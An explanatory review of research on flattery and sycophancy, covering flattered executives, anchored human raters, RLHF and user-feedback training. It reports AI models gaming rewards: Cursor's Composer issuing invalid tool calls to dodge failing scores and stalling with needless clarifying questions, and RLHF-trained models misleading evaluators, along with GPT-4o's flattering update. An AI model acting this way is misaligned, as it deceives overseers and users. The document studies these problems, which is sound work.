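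Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta tested the effect of insincere flattery with an obvious motive. Participants read an impersonal leaflet in which a department store praised their excellent sense of fashion. According to the researchers' university, HKUST (2010), people who had five seconds to answer each question rated the store much more favourably than people who had time to think. The second group had corrected for the flattery, but their favourable first reaction remained.

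Chan and Sengupta had participants choose between a coupon for a store that had flattered them and one for a store that had not. Of those who chose at once, 54% took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later. Chan and Sengupta think that participants' deliberate correction for the flattery had faded by then, but the pleasant feeling had not. Bad news about the store, such as high prices and a narrow range of clothes, also lowered people's considered opinion of it but not their immediate one.

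These results pass the test for reinforcement in one respect, because the praise still had an effect when people knew it was insincere. But the leaflet changed how people felt about the flatterer. It did not make them repeat something they had been doing, which is what reinforcement strictly means. The stakes were also very small, and one of the studies involved only 55 students, according to HKUST.

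Liking a deputy who flatters her can hurt a leader even if she discounts his compliments. She may promote him anyway, just as many of the managers rewarded agreement from workers they had reason to suspect. Her staff would then learn that flattery is rewarded, and the people who stayed candid would have less influence over her next decision.

### Wanting to believe it

Before showing participants the leaflet, Chan and Sengupta had some write about something they would like to change in themselves and others about a trait they valued. Scientific American's *Flattery Will Get You Far* reports that self-criticism strengthened the effect of the flattery and self-affirmation weakened it. Flattery seems to satisfy a wish to think well of oneself, which would explain why it has less effect on people who already do.

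Plutarch similarly thought that self-love makes each of us our own first and greatest flatterer, so we readily accept an outsider who confirms our opinion. Eylon and Heyd hold the recipient partly responsible because flattery, unlike a lie, works only if its target cooperates, usually by suppressing doubts about the flatterer's motives. They cite the conspirator in Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* who plans to flatter Caesar by telling him that he hates flatterers.

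They conclude that an ordinary lie damages someone's interests, while flattery can damage the person, who gradually loses the ability to tell respect from a pleasant imitation of it. They trace this idea to Plato, who compared flattery to pastry cooking, which pleases people and passes for something as good for them as medicine.

The philosophers' claim is about character and doesn't predict how much worse a flattered person's decisions will be. Estimating that requires records of the decisions flattered people made.

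### Flattered chief executives

Park, Westphal and Stern (2011), in *Set Up for a Fall*, provide the most direct evidence. In January 2001 they wrote to the chief executives of 1,350 American public companies with more than $100 million in sales, and 572 replied. They analysed the 451 who stayed in office for at least three more years and whose outside directors also answered questions. They also surveyed people in a position to flatter these executives, and 3,135 responded. Most of these were outside directors and top managers at other companies, not subordinates, and might want a recommendation for a board seat or a job.

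The researchers measured three things:

- **Flattery.** Colleagues counted how often in the past year they had, for example, exaggerated the executive's insight into a strategic issue or agreed with a view they did not fully share.
- **Overconfidence.** Executives rated their own strategic judgment and leadership against those of other chief executives, and the researchers subtracted the average rating their colleagues gave them.
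- **Change of strategy.** The researchers tracked how much the company's spending on advertising, research, plant and overheads, its debt and its range of businesses changed over the next two years.

The average colleague admitted to exaggerating the executive's insight 3.6 times in the year and to overstating agreement 3.3 times. The executives' own counts of such remarks were close to these. Much of the flattery was true but selective. One manager recalled congratulating a chief executive on leading his company through a rough patch. An improving industry might have been the main reason for the recovery, the manager said, "but I didn't mention that".

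Park and colleagues found the following chain:

1. Executives who outranked their colleagues socially, through things like prestigious board seats, elite universities and exclusive clubs, received more flattery.
2. Those who received more flattery were more overconfident.
3. When a company was doing badly compared with its competitors, an overconfident executive changed its strategy less.
4. Companies that changed less tended to go on doing badly.
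5. Poor results made dismissal more likely. At struggling companies, an executive who received one standard deviation more flattery than average was eventually 64% more likely to lose the job.

Park and colleagues also asked how often executives heard bad news from people they worked with, such as problems in operations, new competitive threats or complaints from investors. Flattered executives heard bad news about as often as the others did. Flattery was still linked to keeping a failing strategy after the researchers controlled for the information each executive had received. These findings count against false information as the explanation, at least for facts about the company. The executives appear to have known that performance was poor but believed that their strategy, or their own ability to carry it out, would fix it.

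A count of bad news is an imperfect measure, though, because it leaves out the warnings that colleagues withheld, and an executive whose company was in deeper trouble should have heard more warnings. The praise was also false information about the executive's ability, so in that respect harm to self-image is a special case of false information. Outside data on ability are unusually hard to get. A chief executive's results also depend on the industry, the economy and her predecessors, so no audit can measure exactly how good she is.

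The results don't rule out reinforcement either. Some of the compliments praised the strategy itself, and an executive might keep a strategy because it brings praise, without thinking any better of herself. The evidence that flattery worked through overconfidence makes this less likely. The clearest test of self-image would be whether flattery about strategy also makes executives bolder elsewhere, such as in borrowing for a private investment, but Park and colleagues measured only company strategy.

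Park and colleagues' study also has more general limits. Flattery wasn't randomly assigned, and executives who were already sure of themselves may have received more of it. The researchers checked for this using an earlier measure of overconfidence, available in 313 cases, and separately checked for narcissism, and the main results held. Still, the simple correlation between flattery and overconfidence was only 0.24, so flattery was associated with about 6% of the variation in overconfidence between executives. Treating the gap between an executive's opinion and her colleagues' as overconfidence also assumes that the colleagues were right, but she may know things about her own work that they don't. The sample was entirely American, and psychologists disagree about whether people in countries such as China and Japan overrate themselves as much.

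Even with these limits, the study gives reason to expect leaders to gain less from better information. A chief executive who set up honest reporting throughout the company could still make the same mistake if she read the accurate figures as proof that her subordinates had carried out a good plan badly.

### What flattery could change in a machine

False praise can affect an AI system in three ways. It can produce a wrong label, which records a wrong answer as right. It can produce a wrong reward, which makes the system more likely to give the kind of answer that was praised. It could also change the system's description of itself.

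The simplest harm is a wrong label. For example, a user thanks a coding assistant for a repair without trying it, and the assistant's memory records a success. Outside data, in this case the results of the program's own tests, would remove the harm.

Wrong rewards do harm even when a model can recognize that they are wrong, because training reinforces whatever scores well. A language model that could explain why its users overpraise confident answers would still learn from that praise to give more of them. An executive who sees through her deputies' flattery can try to resist it, but for a model, somebody has to correct the reward itself.

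It is harder to tell from a model's behaviour whether it is responding to information or to approval. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tried to separate the two in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They studied models giving way to users, rather than users flattering models, but their results also bear on how a model treats anything a user asserts. They gave four leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, multiple-choice questions that the models could answer correctly, then added a claim that a particular wrong answer was right and varied who made it.

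The models often adopted the wrong answer, and did so more often when it came from an apparently reliable source than when it came from the user. They followed a source more often when its stated record was more accurate. When the user and a trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's, which a tendency to please the user would not explain by itself.

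Shapira and colleagues then told the models who would see the answer, either the user, who might reply, or only a private grader checking the facts. The user's false belief shifted the answers by about the same amount in both versions, which suggests that the models were treating the belief as evidence and giving it too much weight. But the researchers also told the models in both versions that their score depended only on being correct, which may have removed much of the reason to seek approval. The models might also have learned to agree with users during training and kept the habit when no user would see the answer. And they followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

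If models take users' statements as evidence, a false "that worked perfectly" in a conversation would do harm mainly by misinforming them, and a reliable source that contradicted it should limit the damage. This is an inference from how the models handled factual claims, since nobody in these experiments praised their work.

The same experiments show that making a model more sceptical of users can also make it less responsive to good sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion only 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But it also followed a credible source only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5, even though half of the suggestions in this comparison were correct. Instructing models not to defer to users also made them less responsive to good sources.

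Shapira and colleagues found part of the reason inside two smaller open models. They identified 1,000 weights, out of billions, that supported deference to users, and set them to zero. The models deferred less and did about as well as before on general tasks, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. The researchers then searched separately for the 1,000 weights behind responses to reliable sources, and about a third were also in the first set. The result fairly closely resembles Eylon and Heyd's over-suspicious person, who escapes flattery by giving up honest praise.

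### Whether a model has a self-image to inflate

Although a model can't grow vain in any ordinary sense, training can change how it describes itself. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in *Tell me about yourself* (2025). They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to choose the riskier of two economic options, using examples that never named this tendency. When asked about itself afterwards, the model described itself as inclined to take risks. Another version, trained to write insecure code, described its code as insecure.

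So a model's description of itself can follow from how its developers trained it, even though nobody told it what to say. These self-descriptions were broadly accurate, however, whereas flattery does harm by making self-descriptions inaccurate. Park's executives rated themselves higher than their colleagues thought they deserved. The equivalent in a model would be rating its ability above its measured performance because people had praised it too much. Betley and colleagues trained models to have real habits and did not test the effect of undeserved praise.

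A second step is missing. An inflated self-description would matter only if it changed what the model did, for example by making it check its work or ask for help less often. A model might describe itself as an excellent programmer and still check its programs as carefully as before.

Checking whether the harm spreads to unrelated decisions is also a less reliable test for machines than for people. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to give harmful answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. All of a model's behaviour depends on the same weights, so rewarding one habit can directly change others. Harm that spreads in a model could therefore come from reinforcement alone.

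A better experiment would use the memory of a deployed system, where the weights don't change. Researchers could give one copy of a model notes full of unearned praise for its tax advice, give another copy neutral notes, and ask both to write programs. They would compare each copy's stated and actual programming ability, and how often it tested its code before handing it over. If the praised copy claimed more skill and tested less, with no difference in ability, that would be evidence of harm through self-image. If only its tax answers changed, false information would be the simpler explanation.

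## Do people who rate AI output judge it independently?

To tell whether praise has inflated a model's view of itself, researchers need a separate measure of how good its work is, and that measure often comes from human raters. The argument that AI systems are exempt from this problem also relies on raters, whose feedback should be honest because they are paid and don't fear the model or want anything from it. But honest raters are not always independent. They judge independently if they catch a model's mistakes as often as they would have avoided the same mistakes working alone.

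Raters can lose their independence in several ways:

- They see the model's answer before they have formed a view, and their own judgment moves towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring.
- They check the answer instead of working out their own, and accept whatever looks plausible.
- They take confident or polished writing as a sign of accuracy.
- They run out of time and rely on quick clues.

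### Correcting a machine's first draft

Researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. To train and test language software, they needed text that people had labelled, for example by marking each word as a noun or a verb. Labelling was slow, so they often let a program make a first attempt and asked people to correct it.

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, labelled parts of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, some from scratch and some by correcting a program's labels. Correcting gave better labels, and even a rather inaccurate program saved time, but the program's output also biased the results.

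Anchoring did more damage when people marked the grammatical structure of whole sentences. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), by Berzak, Huang and colleagues, found that people who edited a program's analysis produced worse labels than people who worked without one. The edited labels also made such programs look more accurate than they were. A sentence's structure leaves more room for interpretation than the type of a single word, which may explain why the two studies found different effects on quality.

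### Suggestions from language models

Language models can now suggest labels for almost any text, including labels that depend on interpretation. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested how much these suggestions influence people. Paid online workers read 200 quotes from community discussions in New York about health and vaccination during the Covid pandemic, and chose from 20 labels for each quote, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

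One group of workers worked alone, while three other groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen. Without suggestions, the majority of workers chose 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. With them, the majority chose 81 to 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. All five workers agreed with GPT-4's label 8% of the time when they worked alone and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

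The assisted workers did not seem careless. They took no less time than the unassisted group, failed simple test questions about as often, and felt more confident that they had understood the task. But they found different things in the discussions. The unassisted workers found only 4 quotes in which people said they had based their vaccination decision on data, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text found 19.

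GPT-4 may have been right, and the workers may have sensibly accepted its help. The experiment's only standard was the majority view of the unassisted workers, which is not very reliable because they often disagreed with one another. However, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama agreed with each other more than either agreed with the unassisted workers. The two models may have interpreted the labels in a similar way that people did not share. If so, agreement among the assisted workers is partly agreement with the models' interpretation.

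Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the labels it had helped to produce. Llama scored 0.44 and 0.79 in the same comparison.

### How anchored labels make a model look better

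An invented example shows where such an increase can come from. On a set of yes-or-no questions, model A's true accuracy is 70%, model B's is 75%, and raters working alone are right 80% of the time. The developers show the raters A's answers before they judge, but never B's. The raters adopt A's answer on some questions and judge the rest as they would have alone. The developers then use the raters' answers as the answer key for both models. The mistakes of A, B and the raters are unrelated unless a rater adopts A's answer.

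| Share of questions on which raters adopt A's answer | Accuracy of the answer key | A's measured accuracy | B's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| 25% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 63.8% |
| 50% | 75% | 81% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 72.5% | 90.5% | 61.3% |

When the raters work alone, both models score below their true accuracy because some of the "errors" are the raters' mistakes, but B still scores higher. When the raters adopt A's answer half the time, A matches the answer key on all of those questions and on 62% of the others, as before, so its score is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 62 = 81%. The worse model now seems far better, even though the answer key has become less accurate.

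Hiring more raters makes this worse. If five unassisted raters vote on each question, the majority is right 94% of the time, and A scores 68%, close to its true accuracy of 70%. If each of the five independently adopts A's answer half the time, A scores 90%. When A is wrong, the five outvote it only 32% of the time, because they often share its mistake.

Few developers would knowingly test a model on labels it had suggested, but Schroeder and colleagues point out that such testing becomes more likely as companies build systems in which people simply review and approve a model's output.

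### When the answer key comes from the model's own training data

The same thing can happen if a model has learned the quirks of the answer key. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did this twice, at least four weeks apart, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI assistant. With the assistant, they gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the assistant's and could change theirs.

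The X-rays came from a labeled public collection, and the assistant had learned from other images in the same collection. Judged by the collection's labels, the students were right 60.4% of the time alone and 65.3% with the assistant, a statistically significant gain. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the images without seeing the labels, and placed 23 of the 50 in an uncertain middle grade. On the other 27, judged by the new grades, the students improved only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis.

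Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images, where the radiologists could not say what the right answer was. By the collection's labels, the assistant led students to correct 116 diagnoses on those images and change 26 correct ones to wrong ones. Baltay and colleagues do not claim that the new grades are more accurate, because the three readers often disagreed before they discussed the images. They found that the measured value of AI help depended on whose answers counted as correct.

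### Answers that sound right

People who rate chatbots usually judge whole answers, and the answer itself can influence their judgment. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of paid workers to score 900 answers overall from 1 to 5, and a second group to mark errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. The single scores that developers often collect can therefore hide many factual errors.

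They then tested whether tone affects how many mistakes people notice. They secretly instructed the models to answer either assertively or in a cautious, uncertain way, and had workers rate 1,500 answers. The researchers checked a sample themselves to estimate the true error rates. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in the assertive answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written without either instruction, although the researchers found fewer.

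A general bad impression also affected the workers' judgment. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed an answer written for a different question. Workers rightly called it irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong, even though an answer's accuracy doesn't depend on the question. The researchers did the expert checking themselves, so the true error rates are only estimates. Tone is still a concern because answers that seemed more assertive also got higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.68). Training on such scores could teach a model to sound confident.

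Evaluators recruited by Wen and colleagues made more errors judging a model's answers after it was trained with RLHF. The most worrying error is accepting a wrong answer, and the researchers counted cases of this on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What the training reward imitated | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
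| Questions on a passage | Verdicts on answers to this kind of question | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in at least as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes for each passage question in both cases, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the set-up, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible people do not explain the result. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58% for the program from the model before RLHF.

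In a control run, Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead. The model gave more correct answers, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This helps identify the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning by itself, as the cause of the misleading answers.

Time pressure probably contributed too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish about a fifth of that within the three-minute limit, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the evidence the model quoted. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their experiment can't show how much of the effect would disappear if raters had an hour.

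### A stronger model and weaker raters

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues studied GPT-5-mini in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). The model is stronger than Wen's and was usually more accurate than the people judging with it. More than 420 online participants answered questions on subjects including science, long documents and whether a conversation involved deception. On the main test set, the model was right 68.9% of the time, while the majority answer of a few participants was right 49.9% of the time.

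The researchers then picked the questions on which the model was least confident and showed new participants its two likeliest answers, each with a short explanation. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But most of the gain was on questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, it rose by only 5.3 points, which could have been chance. Participants also tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

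Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, but it is milder than what Wen and colleagues found. The model's wrong suggestions didn't help people, but they didn't measurably lower people's accuracy either. The questions were very hard for both the participants and the model, so participants may have had few correct answers of their own to abandon. The experiment did not compare the model before and after RLHF, so it doesn't show whether training still teaches much larger models to mislead their raters.

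### Whether expertise protects people

Online workers and school students have little knowledge to check a model's answer against. Radiologists have a lot, but they also show *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, identifies an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest estimate of the size of this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

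| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the readings wrong when the system's suggestion was wrong. The product was fictional, and 12 of its 40 suggestions were wrong, a high rate for a tool that hospitals would buy. The experiment therefore measures how much people trust advice they believe comes from AI, not how often that trust harms patients.

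Other experts did better. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly flagged. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the wrongly flagged scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable both with and without it. The result for very experienced readers is encouraging, but each group had only three readers.

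Warnings do not always make people judge AI output independently. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review of the risks, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed an AI system's wrong advice even after the researchers told them it was unreliable.

Raters' stated confidence may be an even weaker signal than their verdicts. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their mammogram readings after seeing an AI's output. When they changed the category, some had noticed something they had missed, and others trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A developer who gave extra weight to confident ratings would then be giving extra weight to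 the model's own output.

People can also reject a machine's advice when they should accept it. Five radiology societies warn of both this error and its opposite, automation bias, in their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*. All these experiments measure how people respond to advice over a short period, so they don't measure the separate problem of gradual skill loss over months of use.

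### Evidence that suggestions help

According to *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studies of radiologists have found that AI support improves their performance overall. This is compatible with Dratsch's results if real systems are usually right, because the benefit of many good suggestions can outweigh the harm from a few bad ones. A rater who follows a good model closely may give more accurate labels than one who works alone, while adding almost no judgment of their own.

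Anchoring also seems weaker where people can easily check the answer. For *The OpenDeID corpus for patient de-identification*, two people marked names and other identifying details in 2,100 hospital pathology reports. Such details, like telephone numbers, are easy to recognize without help, and machine suggestions made the work faster but changed its quality very little. In *Pre-annotation Matters*, Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff had people correct grammatical labels for an Alsatian dialect, produced by programs with little or no training on the task. The people produced good labels and adjusted their effort on corrections to how good the program's attempt seemed.

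Raters hold on to their opinions better when they commit to them before seeing the AI's. In *Supporting Researcher Control in AI-Assisted Social Media Analysis* (2026), participants changed only about 16% of their labels after seeing an AI's suggestions, and about half of their final labels still differed from the AI's. The students in the X-ray experiment, who also decided first, changed 243 of 2,550 diagnoses (just under 10%), and a third of their final answers contradicted the assistant's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on labelling statements by the kind of person who made them, people saw the model's output only after they had judged. The researchers kept a record of the independent judgments and could still use the model to find examples that people had overlooked.

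These figures aren't directly comparable with Schroeder's because the tasks and people differed. They fit the idea that order matters, but an experiment that varied only the order would be better evidence.

AI judges, like people, anchor on earlier judgments. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked language models to classify items that came with a label from an earlier judgment. A wrong earlier label stopped the models from making 48% of the corrections they would otherwise have made, and turned about 10% of their correct judgments into wrong ones. Telling the models to ignore the label did not reduce the total effect.

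### Which tasks still give an independent signal

Human ratings are most likely to be independent when raters can check an answer against something the model did not supply, and have the time and skill to do so. Marking names in a hospital report meets this condition, and so does looking up a simple fact. Xu and colleagues found that people did well on factual questions that needed only one search. Running a program is a good check only if the tests are thorough, and the tests Wen's evaluators used often were not.

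Raters can independently judge answers about a long document if they have read it, but not if they have three minutes and a page of quotations chosen by the model. Independent judgment is weakest for borderline medical images and interpretive labels, because even experts have no agreed answer. On such tasks, ratings from people who saw the model's answer first are poor evidence that it was right.

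Raters are still the best judges of whether an answer pleased them, but not necessarily of whether it was correct. They may also notice things that a model misses. On the deception questions, people were good at spotting manipulation and the warning signs of everyday fraud, while the model was better at recognizing technical threats. On one set of these questions, the majority of participants did slightly better than the model, at 83.3% against 81.7%.

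Raters who never see the model's answer can still share its mistakes, because some questions are hard for everyone. In Xu's experiment, the model got about 31% of the questions wrong. The model was wrong and the unaided participants were right on only 8.9% of all questions, so people would have caught roughly three in ten of the model's mistakes. The participants got about half of all questions right, so they would have caught about half of the mistakes if their errors had been independent of the model's.

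## What happens when AI systems are trained on their users' reactions

The raters in these experiments were paid to judge answers to other people's questions, whereas users judge answers to their own, and many need the system to get their work done. If people who rely on an AI system give it unreliable feedback, the effects should show up when a company trains on its users' reactions. Cursor and OpenAI have both published accounts of training this way.

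### Cursor's five-hour loop

Cursor makes a code editor in which an AI model called Composer writes and changes programs at the user's request. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments that imitate real projects. Jackson and colleagues, who work at Cursor, note that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who uses it, so they also train Composer on real users. The loop has five steps:

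1. Cursor releases a version of Composer, and the editor records how users respond to its work.
2. The company condenses billions of words and code fragments from these interactions into reward signals.
3. It calculates how to change the model's weights to earn more reward.
4. It runs the new version through its own tests to check that nothing important has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version, and the loop starts again.

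This speed helps because the model then learns from reactions to its current behaviour. Training it on reactions to an older version would make it easier to push a habit past the point where it is useful.

Cursor tested the retrained Composer 1.5 by giving different versions of the model to different users. With the retrained version, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Cursor measured them itself. The first two are also based on the kind of user behaviour that the training rewards, so they aren't independent evidence that the code was better.

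Composer also found ways to avoid bad scores. It works by issuing tool calls, such as commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, and Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. This would pay off if, for example, a success scored +1, a failure −1 and a discarded attempt 0. An honest attempt at a task the model completes 30% of the time would then score −0.4 on average, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

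In a subtler problem, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is sensible when a request is vague, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. Without a fix, the model would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the problem through its monitoring and changed the reward.

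Users reported nothing false in either case. Composer had changed which of its attempts received a score. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with among real users, because cheating in a simulation simply raises the model's score, while people trying to get work done are less forgiving. That seems right for programs that visibly fail. But they report that monitoring, not user complaints, caught the needless questions, and their wider claim that a higher reward means a better model holds only if the reward "truly captures what users want".

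### The GPT-4o update

Bad personal advice can feel good to a user for a long time, whereas bad code may fail within minutes. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company watched early use over the weekend, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

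The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the users' ratings probably amplified the shift, because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

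An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 0.6 higher. Training combines the two as a weighted average, so the flattering answer wins once the ratings carry more than a third of the weight. If the ratings start with no weight and two separate changes each add 20 percentage points, either change alone passes a test for flattery, but together they bring the weight to 40% and the model starts to flatter.

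OpenAI's checks missed the problem. The model did well on the standard tests, but none of the tests that decided a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the model, but such trials look at ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so they measured much the same approval that the training had just rewarded. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI launched anyway because of the users' positive reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

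In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would block a launch over such problems even when user trials looked good.

These accounts come from OpenAI, which made the mistake, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effect of the other changes. Developers elsewhere may have given in to users' displeasure more directly. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a claim by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained for flattery after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities.

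### How training amplifies agreement

The theory in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* explains when training on such a reward makes a model agree more with false beliefs. It starts from the same RLHF formula as before, with reward *r* and penalty weight β. Suppose a user states something false. Some of the original model's possible answers agree and the others correct the user. Let *p* be the original chance of agreeing, and let *A* and *C* be the average of exp(*r*/β) over the agreeing and the correcting answers. Then

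change in the chance of agreeing = *p*(1 − *p*)(*A* − *C*) / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*C*)

Agreement therefore rises exactly when *A* is larger than *C*. If the penalty is heavy, this happens when agreeing answers earn a higher reward on average. If it is light, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make *A* larger even when the average reward for agreeing is lower.

In the next example, the original model agrees with the user half the time. Every answer that corrects the user gets a reward of 0.3. Of the answers that agree, nine in ten get nothing, but one in ten is so charming that it gets 2, so the average for agreeing is 0.2.

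| Weight of the penalty (β) | *A* (agreeing) | *C* (correcting) | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 49.7% |
| 1 | 1.64 | 1.35 | 54.8% |
| 0.5 | 6.36 | 1.82 | 77.7% |

A developer who checked only the average reward would conclude that this reward favours correction. Light training would even support that conclusion.

The same thing can happen without retraining if a developer has the model write several drafts and shows the user the one with the highest reward. In the example, the best of ten drafts agrees with the false belief about 40% of the time, less often than the original model does. The best of fifty agrees 92% of the time, because fifty drafts will almost certainly include one of the charming ones.

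The factor *p*(1 − *p*) also matters. It is largest when the model is undecided and close to zero when it almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a biased reward changes a confident model's answers less. If the original model agreed only 2% of the time, the training in the last row would raise this to about 7%, a much smaller change than from 50% to 78%.

Of all the models that agree with false beliefs no more than the original did, the proposed correction picks the one closest to the ordinarily trained model. There is exactly one such model, and developers can obtain it by subtracting a penalty from the reward for agreeing answers. In the last row of the table, a penalty of 0.625 would bring the chance of agreeing back to 50%. The calculation requires knowing which beliefs are false and which answers endorse them. The correction also does not remove sycophancy the original model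 already had. In the computational experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common, and they caused the model's behaviour to drift in every configuration tested.

### Where the preference for agreement comes from

Many users are right, so agreement is not always flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) looked for *inappropriate* agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or questioned. They used a language model to grade three large collections of human choices between answers. Its verdicts matched human ones in about 92% of the cases they checked.

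| Collection | Who chose | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in favour of agreeing with false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining themselves as users | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of an open website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

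People preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the usual explanation, that people like agreement and so teach models to flatter, is too simple. The large gap for false moral claims on Chatbot Arena is more worrying, because people there judged answers to their own questions. The three collections also differ in other ways, including the kinds of question, so the table can't show that being a user caused the difference.

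A weak preference can have a strong effect after training. In HH-RLHF, excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time. A standard reward model would convert those odds to a reward gap of about 0.35. With β at 0.25, a model that used to agree half the time would then agree about 80% of the time. This calculation illustrates how much training can magnify a preference, but it doesn't describe any real model because it assumes the same preference on every question, which the data contradict.

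Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested two sources of agreement that do not involve human raters. One is the written list of values that developers increasingly have a language model use to score answers. The researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make the scoring model favour flattery, such as empathy and social harmony, and trained a small model with scoring rules that either emphasized or played down each value. Emphasizing these values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Values chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

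Personal information had the largest effect. A profile of the user placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points on average across 14 models. Earlier conversation with an unrelated person also raised it, while long neutral text lowered it slightly. So a model can become more sycophantic as its memory fills with personal material, without any change to its weights. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

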